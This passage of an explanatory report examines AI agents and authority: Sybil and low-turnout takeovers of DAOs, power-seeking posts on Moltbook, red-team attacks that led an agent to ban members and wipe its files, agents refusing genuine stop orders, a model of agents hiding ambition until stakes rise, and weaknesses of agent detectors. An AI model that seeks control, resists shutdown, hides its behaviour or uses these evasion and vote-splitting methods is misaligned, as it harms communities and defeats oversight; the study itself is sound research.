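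A DAO vote can have very few voters. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that two wallets voted on a proposal to close Abracadabra, a project whose stablecoin had lost nearly all its value. Earlier in 2026, another vote with low participation had put a new group in charge of the project. The closure passed on the second attempt, after the quorum was cut tenfold. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, puts the value of the tokens needed to meet the new quorum at roughly $26,000.

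*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* finds that adding delegation, staking (locking tokens up for a time) or a requirement to register tokens before they count can concentrate voting power further in DAOs that use token voting. The study covers 48 large DAOs on Ethereum. Registration and staking probably exclude holders who don't bother with the extra step.

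Some DAOs use shares instead of tradable tokens. In MolochDAO, which funds work on Ethereum, members vote on whether to issue shares to an applicant, usually in return for a contribution to the treasury. Each share carries a vote, and members can't sell their shares. Wealth still matters, because a larger contribution can bring more shares, but an attacker can't quietly buy a majority on an exchange. Members can also hand back their shares for a proportional part of the treasury, for example if they dislike a decision.

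Reputation voting shifts power from the wealthiest token holders to the busiest workers. Founders also hold power at first, because Colony lets a new organisation award reputation to its existing team. A founder who does nothing for a year loses about nine-tenths of that reputation, whereas a large token holder can be inactive for just as long without losing any tokens.

These differences follow from the rules and do not establish that power is more evenly spread in practice under shares or reputation. If a DAO has only four active workers, power will be concentrated under any rule that rewards work. Most measurements also come from token voting, which is far more common. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* examines a platform for reputation voting that quickly raised millions in funding, but only 92 organisations were available to study.

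The more important difference for an agent is what it would have to supply to gain control: money in a token DAO, the members' consent and often money in a share DAO, and work that someone approves in a reputation DAO. Agents have the clearest advantage in reputation DAOs.

### Splitting one voter into many

Some DAOs try to limit the power of wealthy holders by making votes depend less on the number of tokens. The simplest way is to give every account one vote. Quadratic voting is a compromise in which casting v votes costs v² tokens, so a budget of B tokens buys √B votes. A holder with 100 times as many tokens as another gets only ten times as many votes.

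Under both rules, people can gain votes by posing as several voters. In quadratic voting, someone who divides B tokens equally among k accounts gets √(kB) votes in total, which is √k times the √B votes that one account would get. Dividing the tokens among 100 accounts therefore gives ten times as many votes.

| Rule | 10,000 tokens in one account | The same tokens in 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 votes | 10,000 votes |
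| Quadratic voting | 100 votes | 1,000 votes |
| One vote per account | 1 vote | 100 votes |

Under quadratic voting, a person with one account would need a million tokens to match the 1,000 votes in the table. Under token voting, extra accounts can only hide a growing stake, as Humpy's accounts did. The voting rules that most limit the power of wealthy holders are therefore the easiest for a Sybil attacker to exploit, unless the DAO can check that each account belongs to a different person.

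Creating an account that others accept as genuine usually costs something. If each account costs c tokens, an attacker with a budget of B tokens who creates k accounts has B − ck tokens left for votes and gets √(k(B − ck)) votes in total. The maximum is B/(2√c) votes, which the attacker reaches by spending half the budget on accounts.

Under quadratic voting, an attacker with 10,000 tokens and a cost of 100 tokens per account does best by creating 50 accounts and casting ten votes from each, for a total of 500. If the cost falls to one token, the attacker can create 5,000 accounts and cast one vote from each. The attacker's votes grow in proportion to their budget, so doubling it doubles their votes, while an honest voter who doubles their tokens gets only about 41% more.

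### What an agent adds

Agents mostly lower that cost per account. Anyone can open 100 wallets, but giving each one a believable history is tedious. The owner has to join discussions from each account, express slightly different opinions, and sometimes vote on matters they don't care about. A language model can write for all 100 accounts, and an agent can keep them active for months. In the formula, making accounts 100 times cheaper gives the attacker ten times the votes. The saving is much smaller where a check requires a separate phone or identity document for each account, because an agent still has to get hold of those.

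An agent can also attend every vote. Suppose it controls 2% of a DAO's tokens. It would cast 13% of the votes on a controversial proposal if holders of another 13% of tokens took part, but 57% on a quiet one if holders of only another 1.5% did. It doesn't need to persuade anyone or buy more tokens if it has a proposal ready when few others vote. Balietti and colleagues present constant attendance as a benefit of agents, which could vote for their users on Sunday nights or during the summer holidays. Those are also good times for an attacker to hold a vote, unless other holders have agents too.

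Agents are also well suited to finding vulnerable DAOs. Blockaid points out that the weaknesses behind the 2026 takeovers were visible in the DAOs' public settings, such as the quorum and the delay before a proposal takes effect. An ordinary program can list DAOs whose treasuries are worth more than a majority of their votes. An agent could also read each DAO's forum to see whether anyone is still paying attention, work out what each contract can do, and write a proposal that looks like routine maintenance.

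DL News reports that, in a related test of AI agents, Anthropic gave its models 2,849 recently deployed blockchain contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws and wrote attacks worth $3,694, at a cost of $3,476. The profit was small, but the cost of running models has been falling. These attacks exploited faulty code, whereas a governance takeover usually relies on code that works as intended.

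An agent's lack of capital would have been a weak barrier in several of these cases. An agent with a modest wallet could have paid the $600 it cost to take control of BarnBridge, and one that could write a flash-loan attack would have needed little of its own money to control X100. An agent could also earn the money through a long period of paid work in a reputation DAO, since members receive the organisation's token as well as reputation and can sell the token.

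Defenders can use the same abilities, but noticing an attack is not enough to stop it. Blockaid publicly warned about two dangerous proposals at BarnBridge the day before the theft, but the theft still happened. Term Finance, a lending service, made proposals wait seven days and let the people who supplied its money veto them. An attacker still took an estimated $8.5 million through its governance system in August 2026, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). An agent watching for attacks needs to warn someone who is able and willing to stop the proposal in time.

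### A public record for agents

An agent that wants people to trust it with work or votes could try to build a record that follows it from one organisation to another. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, is meant to provide one. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's three registries, which are public lists kept on the blockchain. The identity registry gives an agent a lasting identifier, the reputation registry holds feedback from those who have dealt with it, and the validation registry records checks on its work. PAN Network, one of the few projects Xia and colleagues found using the standard, combines it with a payment system so that agents can find services, agree on a price and pay one another.

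Registration does not give an agent a vote anywhere, but a DAO might consult the registry when choosing a delegate or deciding whom to pay, which would create an incentive to fake the record.

The cheapest way to inflate an agent's reputation would be for an operator to register many agents and have them praise one another. If ten real clients give an agent an average of 40 out of 100, and 90 invented ones give it 100, its average rises to 94. Someone reading the ratings could give less weight to clients with no history, but the operator could build histories by having the invented clients buy small services from each other. The payments would be real, but the operator would lose only the transaction fees, because the money would move between their own wallets.

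A record of real, competent work can also mislead, as Jia Tan's did at xz. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, so somebody could buy an agent with a good reputation. Even without a sale, the operator can replace the model behind the identifier. Xia and colleagues note in their formal description of an agent that its underlying model may be opaque to others. A DAO can learn little about a new model from feedback on the account's past work.

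The validation registry is harder to game, because a validator can repeat a calculation or demand cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the result. This works best for tasks with a checkable answer. A validator can confirm that an agent calculated a treasury's balance correctly, but has no comparable test of whether it will spend the money wisely. The standards are also new, and Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 that deal directly with AI or agents had been finalized.

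### Takeovers and the missing agent

There is no publicly documented case of an autonomous agent taking over a DAO. The accounts of BonkDAO, BarnBridge, X100 and Hifi Finance describe attackers without mentioning AI. That omission is weaker evidence that no agent was involved than it would be for a forum, where people can read what a suspected agent writes. A DAO attacker may leave only transactions, which look the same whether a person, a script or an agent sent them. Security experts told DL News they were convinced attackers were using AI against financial projects on a large scale, but individual cases are difficult to identify.

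Even if an AI agent were confirmed to have been involved in a takeover, it would be unclear how much the agent had decided, because the blockchain would record the same vote whether a person or the agent made the decisions. A thief might use a model only to search for weak DAOs, then choose the target, buy the tokens and submit the proposal personally. At the other extreme, an agent with a wallet and an instruction to make money might decide on a takeover by itself.

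Some people have openly tried to put an agent in charge of a DAO. Balietti and colleagues describe Ailve DAO, a project designed so that an AI agent analyses and votes on every proposal, can control the result, and pays out funds automatically. Such an agent would not need to farm reputation, buy tokens or invent members, because the designers would have given it control from the start.

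## Whether agents seek authority, and what small cases can show

The designers of Ailve DAO planned to give an agent control, and in most of the earlier cases where we know who set the goal, an operator did. An agent that tried to gain authority without anyone having planned it would be a different problem. Researchers have looked for this behavior on a social network for agents, on chat servers where agents had real administrative rights, and in simulated elections and workplaces.

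### Power-seeking posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where officially only AI agents can post, opened in late January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents five days after its founder began building it. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, counted 27,269 agents and about 137,000 posts over nine days.

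In *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, PropensityLabs, a group that tests AI models for dangerous tendencies, used Google's Gemini model to judge the 1,000 most upvoted posts on Moltbook. The group looked for attempts or proposals to gain influence on Moltbook itself and ignored abstract talk about the outside world. Gemini flagged 93 posts by 65 accounts.

| Category | What it covers | Flagged posts |
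|---|---|---|
| Governance capture | Changing Moltbook's rules or structure to give agents more authority | 55 |
| Resource seeking | Seeking moderator rights, control of communities, technical access or karma | 16 |
| Autonomy seeking | Avoiding human oversight or moderation | 8 |
| Self-preservation | Resisting bans or deletion | 7 |
| Concealment | Hiding communication from humans | 7 |

One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote about 21 (23%) of the flagged posts. It promoted a group called the Coalition, meant to allow "coordination without human oversight", and repeatedly invited other agents to join.

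These posts are mostly proposals, which give the agents who write them no authority. Calling for agents to run a forum is also less surprising on a site built for agents than it would be on Wikipedia. The resource-seeking posts come closest to an agent applying to be a moderator, but that category also includes posts about ways to collect karma, and PropensityLabs gives no separate figure for moderator rights.

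The study's headline finding is that the flagged authors, 0.52% of all agents on Moltbook, had received 64.3% of all upvotes. PropensityLabs concluded that power-seeking is a way to become popular. But it found these authors by starting with the most upvoted posts, so they were certain to be more popular than the average agent. Authors in the same sample who wrote about religion would probably have looked unusually successful too. A fair test would compare the flagged authors with unflagged authors who also wrote top posts.

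PropensityLabs' other figures suggest a much smaller advantage. Flagged posts received about 1.5 times as many upvotes as unflagged ones. If that is a ratio of averages within the sample, the 93 flagged posts received about 13% of the sample's upvotes, and no more than that share of the whole site's. Most of the 64.3% must then have gone to other posts by the same authors. These authors received only 11.9% of all comments, so a few extremely upvoted posts may explain much of the 64.3%.

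PropensityLabs also tested whether agents exposed to power-seeking posts began to imitate them, and found no sign that they did. This early result comes from a few days of data, but it is some evidence against the behaviour spreading between agents.

Humans may have written many of the posts. *humans can post on moltbook*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explained how anyone could post to Moltbook without setting up an agent. In a follow-up, *Humans on Moltbook*, PropensityLabs estimated that humans had written two-thirds of the 1,000 posts and 54 of the 93 flagged ones. The estimate combined a language model's judgement of the writing with statistics such as variation in sentence length, but did not use posting times. PropensityLabs acknowledged that people could have posted text written by AI, or told their agents to seek power.

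The follow-up still found that AI authors were 1.43 times as likely as humans to write a flagged post. Gemini had flagged 39 of about 333 AI-written posts, or 12%, and 54 of about 667 human-written ones, or 8%. However, PropensityLabs thought that Senator_Tommy was most likely an AI. If all of that account's flagged posts were among the 39, the other AI authors wrote 18 flagged posts out of about 312, or 6%, below the human rate. This one account could therefore explain the whole difference, and nobody has published its operator's instructions.

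A few agents did gain informal standing. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* names Dominus, Pith and Eudaemon_0 as accounts that other agents treated as influencers. Their status gave them an audience but no power to make decisions for other members.

### Agents with administrative rights

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes the setup. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, its own storage and the ability to run commands on a virtual machine. The agents talked with their owners, other researchers and each other on Discord. The study was designed to find weaknesses, and one successful attack is enough to show a weakness, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often attacks succeed.

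An agent called Ash could remove members from its Discord server. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and later added a list of banned members and their alleged offences. When asked to enforce the bans as the server's owner, Ash removed the people on the list, including members of the research team. The researcher also added instructions for Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time at first, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied.

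Ash gave up its own position just as easily. After it published six researchers' names without permission, one of them complained, rejected every remedy it offered, and demanded that it leave the server. Ash agreed to leave. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately decided to stay.

Ash refused to delete its entire memory file, replying that it must decline "if forgiveness requires me to cease existing as a coherent agent". A careful assistant should refuse when a stranger asks it to destroy its owner's files, so the refusal doesn't establish self-preservation, though the reply sounds like it. Ash had also just agreed to leave the server, which would have ended its influence there.

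In another attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where it had already met the researcher, because the account's permanent ID number had not changed. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, wiped its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access, so the real owner lost control of the agent to the researcher.

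In all these incidents, a person told Ash what to do. The agents could have acted on their own, because OpenClaw prompts them every half hour and lets them schedule tasks, but they rarely did. They usually asked for instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. This is some evidence that they lacked initiative, although scheduled tasks often failed to run during the first part of the study. The bans show a different danger, that an agent moderating a community may take orders from anyone who phrases them well.

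### Elections among agents

Experiments that make agents compete for a role can test for initiative more directly. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put agents in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A manager could see individual contributions and fine or reward the others. Before each election, held every five rounds, candidates could make speeches and send voters private offers.

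The researchers then gave the manager a salary of five tokens per round. The table shows how many private deals agents offered per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Without a salary | With a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
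| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Three models that had offered no deals began offering them once the job paid. Offers became less common when the manager had to pay three tokens per round. The prompt told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so buying votes for a paid job was a sensible way to follow instructions. The offers that Claude and Qwen made without a salary are harder to explain, but being manager at least protected an agent from another manager's fines. The experimenters ran each set-up only five times and reported no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

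Managers almost never lost office. In single-model groups, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in only four of 48, always between Grok and Claude. The voting rule alone could produce this apparent entrenchment. With five voters, a manager who gets two votes stays in office if the other three votes each go to a different challenger, even if the manager did nothing to divide them.

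Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had agents elect leaders to manage a shared resource that could run out, and gave some candidates selfish personalities and others a concern for the group. Voters mostly chose the group-minded candidates, and the most competitive ones often got no votes. Groups with elected leaders scored 55.4% higher on welfare than groups without leaders, and 16.7% higher than groups with a fixed leader. In the main test with GPT-4o, however, groups with a permanent group-minded leader scored about 221 on average, compared with about 179 for groups with elections. Elections helped mainly by removing the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

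This experiment can't establish whether agents want office, because the researchers wrote the candidates' motives into their prompts. It does suggest that an agent that wanted office would have to present a programme that sounds good for the group. Choosing the wrong candidate can harm the group. In the simulations reported in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the most powerful agent largely determined what happened to a shared resource.

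Agents may also choose a leader for reasons unrelated to that leader's ambition. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader by a three-quarters majority, with no reward for winning. When the agents could see labels showing each other's model family, they divided by label, and they still did so when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours. An agent could therefore become leader because of a meaningless label, without campaigning for the position.

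Longer simulations of agent societies produce evidence that is harder to interpret. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Agents could make rules, distribute resources and punish one another if 70% of voters approved. Four towns each used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. The results ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the entire population, but there was only one town of each kind, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the model and how much to chance. Agents running on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in the single-model towns, which suggests that testing an agent alone may not predict what it will do in a group.

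Outside simulations, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which some agents came to direct many others, though no one had assigned them that role.

### Measuring power-seeking directly

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer, using tasks that gave them a chance to take more control than they needed. For example, an agent told to create an account that could only read log files might also give itself permanent, unrestricted access to the machine. Nambiar works at PropensityLabs.

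A model acting as judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those decisions, or 1.4% of all completed tasks. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. When the researchers told one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to acquire privileges and resist termination, the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge could therefore recognise obvious power-seeking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was capable of it but rarely did it without being told to. The researchers did not repeat this check with the other six models.

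Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because of a misunderstanding. It could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes began the next one without being told to, guessing what the task involved from its name, which the judge counted as taking on unauthorised work. Threatening to terminate agents that failed too many tests did not increase power-seeking overall. The rate before correction was 1% with only the threat and 2% without any added pressure. The difference is small, but if the agents had a general drive for self-preservation, the rate should have been higher with the threat.

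The low rates exclude an important behaviour, refusing a genuine order to stop. In some runs the researchers ordered the agent to abandon its task and included the correct security code. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these orders and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Opus's stated reason was that the orders were probably attempts to deceive it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages. The researchers put these refusals in a separate category, although their own definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. Counting them would give a much higher rate. An agent that can't tell real orders from fake ones will either refuse some real ones or obey some fake ones. Ash lost its files because it too readily accepted that a message came from its owner, so some suspicion is useful.

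Other measurements depend even more on the set-up. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), 17 agents played the citizens and politicians of a small state. The researchers gave them traumatic memories, hidden agendas and beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters". A program then scored their speeches and bills for language about suppressing opponents or bypassing the rules. The average score fell from 1.85 under weak rules to 0.92 with a charter of principles, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also led the debate. The experiment shows that rules can restrain characters written to be ambitious, at least in what they say, but it doesn't measure how ambitious the models would have been without the script.

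### Four explanations for a gain in authority

An agent that gains authority may be following its operator's instructions, gaining it as a side effect of its task, imitating what people write, or pursuing a goal of its own. Each explanation predicts that the behaviour should stop under different conditions.

| Explanation | Possible example | What should happen if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | The SysAdmin runs with orders to acquire privileges | The behaviour stops when someone removes the instruction |
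| A side effect of the task | Agents filling DseWiki with their notes | It stops when the task no longer benefits from the influence |
| Imitation of human text | Manifestos on Moltbook | It changes with the setting and wording, and may not lead to costly action |
| A goal of the model's own | No established case | It continues across different tasks, operators and wordings, even when it harms the assigned task |

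Instructions are the easiest explanation to test, if the operator will share them. They might lead an agent to seek authority without mentioning it. The matplotlib agent's operator similarly denied ordering its attack. An investigator would therefore have to rerun the agent, changing one instruction at a time, including any the agent had written for itself.

An agent can take on a role as an accidental side effect of its work, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro started work that nobody had assigned. But an agent may also seek a role deliberately because it helps with the task, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. That can be power-seeking even if a person gave the agent its final goal. In that case, the agent should stop seeking the role when it no longer helps, much as offers of deals became less common when the manager's job cost money.

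Agents that write about taking control may well be imitating the human writing they learned from, which includes political speeches, forum revolts and stories about robot uprisings. A model placed on a new social network for AI agents might produce a manifesto because that is what usually comes next in such a story. To test this, researchers could describe the same choice in dull administrative terms and check whether an agent that writes about taking control accepts moderator rights when offered them. Imitation can still do harm, because an agent playing a tyrant can ban real people if it has the right to do so.

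It would be hardest to establish that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers could test this by giving the same model a dozen unrelated tasks in communities with a vacant moderator role, and making the role useful in only half of them. After each task, they would ask the agent to resign if it had taken the role. If the agent sought the role where it was useless, did its assigned work less well to get it, and then found reasons to keep it, that behavior would be difficult to explain in any other way. Evidence from inside the model could also help, because an agent's stated reasons may be incomplete or false.

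Such experiments also have to rule out other explanations. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a test of whether agents break rules to take useful shortcuts. The test uses realistic environments to reduce the effects of role-play, ambiguous instructions and the agent's awareness of being tested. Most cases from real institutions lack these controls, but they have the advantage of involving an actual community.

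### From small stakes to large ones

Small attempts to gain authority are useful evidence because they happen often and leave records. If a model tends to collect unnecessary permissions, the habit will probably show up in thousands of routine tasks long before anyone gives the model control of something important. Investigators can compare versions of the model or change its instructions and see whether it does this less often. They could not make these comparisons with a single attempt to take over a large institution.

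Grok 4 Fast had no power-seeking cases in 400 SysAdmin tasks, but its true rate could still be above zero. By a standard statistical rule, zero cases in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 0.75%. At that rate, agents doing 1,000 tasks a day would make seven or eight power-seeking attempts. The tasks were not fully independent, because each run contained ten in a row, so the uncertainty is greater than this formula gives.

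The main objection to using small cases as evidence is that a strategic system might behave well until the stakes were high enough. Suppose an agent values a moderator's role at 1, and has a 90% chance of getting it unnoticed and a 10% chance of being caught. If it is caught, its developer retrains it, and it loses a 10% chance of winning a larger prize worth *L*. Trying now gives an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.01*L*, so the agent does better to wait if *L* is more than 90. These numbers are invented, but a system that reasoned this way could ignore every small role because it wanted something bigger.

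But an agent that waits may never get its chance, because developers replace models often. This matters less if the agent expects its successors to share its goals. It also has to recognise which opportunities are worth taking and behave consistently until one arises, across many copies that may not be able to communicate. A less patient or less capable system would probably make visible mistakes first. Systems that pursue unusual aims openly, by persuading people or earning money, would also be easier to notice than ones that wait.

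Training further complicates the evidence because it can reduce visible power-seeking more than it reduces power-seeking overall. Suppose that 100 agents in a large population would seek power, 90 openly and ten only when they expected nobody to notice. Developers train against the visible behaviour and stop 81 of the 90. Observers see a fall of 90%, but 19 power-seeking agents remain, ten of them hidden. If 20 of the 81 had learned to hide instead of stopping, 39 would remain, 30 of them hidden, and observers would still see a fall of 90%.

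Nobody knows how often training has the second effect. *PropensityBench* (2025) raises the same question about its own safety tests, where a better score could mean that a model has really improved or that it has learned to avoid the patterns in the test. A model's openness about what it is doing may be one of the first things training removes. In the SysAdmin tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote plainly that it was returning to failed tasks to raise its score above the threshold for termination. Training that penalised such statements might remove them without changing the model's behaviour.

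If people treat both visible attempts to gain authority and the absence of attempts as signs of danger, no evidence can count against the claim that agents are secretly seeking power. Researchers therefore have to say in advance what would count against it. They could offer agents more valuable opportunities with apparently weaker oversight and check whether attempts become more common. If attempts stayed rare as the opportunities became more valuable, there would be less reason to think the agents were waiting for a better chance, though they might still have recognised the test.

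Small cases can also overstate how likely an agent is to seek authority. An agent that writes manifestos on Moltbook may do nothing when it has access to real power, especially if it was only continuing a familiar kind of story. Small cases are better evidence of how institutions respond, because overworked gatekeepers and absent voters make the same mistakes whatever the agent's motive.

### Losing influence without power-seeking

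Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI system tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can put pressure on these institutions by refusing to take part.

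If AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to use it, and those that don't may lose to competitors. People's participation then matters less, and so does the threat to withdraw it. They may keep their formal rights but lose the practical means to make institutions respond. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder to correct problems in another. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers could use its wealth to lobby against laws meant to protect them.

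A small institution could go through the same process quickly. Suppose an open-source project starts using an agent to review pull requests. The maintainers check every review at first, then only the difficult ones. After two years, the people who understood the older code have left and nobody has trained replacements. Nobody promoted the agent and it never asked for a role, but the maintainers, who can still overrule it, no longer know when they should.

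Arbitrum's DAO had a mild version of this problem when some delegates hesitated to take back Event Horizon's votes because the DAO needed a quorum. But the DAO did take back nearly all of them, which supports the main reply to Kulveit and colleagues. That reply is that people who notice they are becoming dependent can change course, and that the law or ownership of the assets may let them do so even when they no longer do the work.

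That reply holds only if enough people still have the time and knowledge to use their rights. Arbitrum had active delegates who read the forum and objected, while DseWiki's only moderator could not keep up with the agents. A test for ambition in the agents would miss this difference. To detect gradual disempowerment, an institution would have to measure how much it depends on its agents, for example by switching them off for a week and counting the decisions its members could still make.

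## Detecting agents among candidates and role-holders

An institution can switch off its agents for a week only if it knows which accounts they use. It may also need to know whether several accounts have the same controller, and whether a known agent is gaining influence. These questions require different evidence. The style of a post may suggest that a language model wrote it, but not who controls the account. An agent that discloses that it is an AI can still come to approve most of a project's changes.

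### Posting times on Moltbook

OpenClaw agents run on a schedule. Moltbook instructed them to wait at least four hours between visits and to decide each time whether to post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this timing to estimate which accounts were posting on their own and which had a person prompting them.

For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is low when the gaps are similar. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 6 minutes, 24 minutes, 15 hours and 30 minutes has the same average gap but scores above 1.5. Li treated a score below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

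Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to get a score. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-prompted, and the rest fell in between. The method therefore flagged about 1,500 accounts as autonomous, or 2.7% of the total.

It probably missed many others, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it posts at a randomly chosen fraction *p* of its wake-ups, its expected score is about √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts at one wake-up in ten scores about 0.95, just below the human-prompted range, even if nobody prompts it.

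A security breach also took Moltbook offline. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the stated start and end times are nearly 68 hours apart. Even a 44-hour gap would give an agent a score of about 1.4 if its other 20 gaps were exactly four hours each. Li removed gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

Li's main test of the method is the shutdown. Operators had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who prompted their agents returned first, but also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did. These explanations conflict, and the interruption itself would make returning accounts look irregular. Li had no accounts whose operators were known, so the method's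 error rate is unknown.

On GitHub or Wikipedia, very regular activity suggests software, but irregular activity does not rule it out, because an agent that answers reviewers' comments will post whenever they arrive. Activity that continues for days without a break for sleep, like MJ Rathbun's 59-hour run, is a better sign, although an operator could easily schedule an agent to stop each night.

### Writing style in code contributions

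Some coding agents sign their work. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line naming Claude as a co-author, but users can change or remove it. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could recognise agents' work without these signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 1,226 repositories and hid the signatures of five coding agents.

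Given one commit by an agent and one by a human, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. It did much worse at flagging individual commits in a test where agents had written 5.9% of them. It caught half of the agents' commits, but two-thirds of the commits it flagged were by humans.

Most of the signal came from the length of the message describing each change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human message in the same projects. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the detector ranked Claude Code's commit above the human's only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An operator could therefore remove much of the evidence by telling the agent to keep its messages short. Human messages have also grown longer since 2020, which makes message length less useful for detection.

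Detectors also perform poorly on agents they were not trained on. One trained on the other four agents caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold the researchers had set. A detector's performance can also change for an agent it was trained on. A detector trained in June 2025 became much worse at recognising GitHub's Copilot agent over the following ten months, then recovered without retraining. The researchers suggest this happened because a standard template became less common in Copilot's messages and later returned.

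Whole pull requests give a detector more text. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.89 for separating agents' pull requests from humans'. F1 combines the share of agents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.65 using only the code. In a stricter test on projects the detector had not seen, the score was 0.81. Ghaleb tested equal numbers of agents and humans, so a much smaller share of the flags would be correct in a project where agents are rare.

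The detector may have been right in some cases that were counted as mistakes. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5%) of the 6,618 pull requests that the dataset listed as human. Of these 6,618, the ones the detector rated more likely than not to be an agent's showed such signs 18.8% of the time.

These tests detect the style of AI tools, which is better evidence that AI was used than that an agent controls the account. A person who writes code alone and asks a model to describe it may get the same test result as an agent that did everything. Horikawa and colleagues describe a maintainer of a media player who closed a pull request that changed 95 files because it looked AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the published evidence doesn't settle who was right.

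### Account history, volume and breadth

A long account history is harder to disguise than one message. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared two detectors on social media accounts. The one that read posts wrongly flagged 13% of humans and missed 32.2% of bots, while the one that used account history wrongly flagged 3.4% and missed 11.8%. Combining them reduced these error rates to 2.2% and 10.2%.

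Repetition is one useful sign of an agent. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures it by compressing an account's sequence of actions, because a repetitive sequence compresses to a smaller size than a varied one. The volume and breadth of activity can also help. The agent Kai Gritun stood out for both, and TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* adds that it copied popular repositories in bulk. An agent that worked steadily on one project would not stand out this way.

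Candidates for authority are especially hard to test. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests exaggerate how well detectors work because they compare bots with randomly chosen people, and it recommends comparing bots with harmless users who post very often. Many candidates for moderator or maintainer are users of that kind. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary members might therefore wrongly flag a much larger share of the people an institution would most like to promote.

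Language models have not judged accounts especially well in published tests. In *MAG-Bot* (2026), a single model was right about 56% of 100 accounts. The published figures imply that the sample contained 73 bots and 27 humans, so calling every account a bot would have been right 73% of the time. They also imply that the model wrongly flagged 13 of the humans. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta and colleagues, 2026) tested four fairly small, older models on a standard set of Twitter accounts, and the best was right 67% of the time. Horikawa and colleagues found that a version of GPT-6 did about as well on code commits as some specially trained detectors.

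### What a flag means when agents are rare

Suppose 1,000 candidates apply for a role, and 20 of them are agents. A test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of humans. It will flag 18 agents and miss two, but it will also flag 49 of the 980 humans, so only 27% of the flagged candidates will be agents.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

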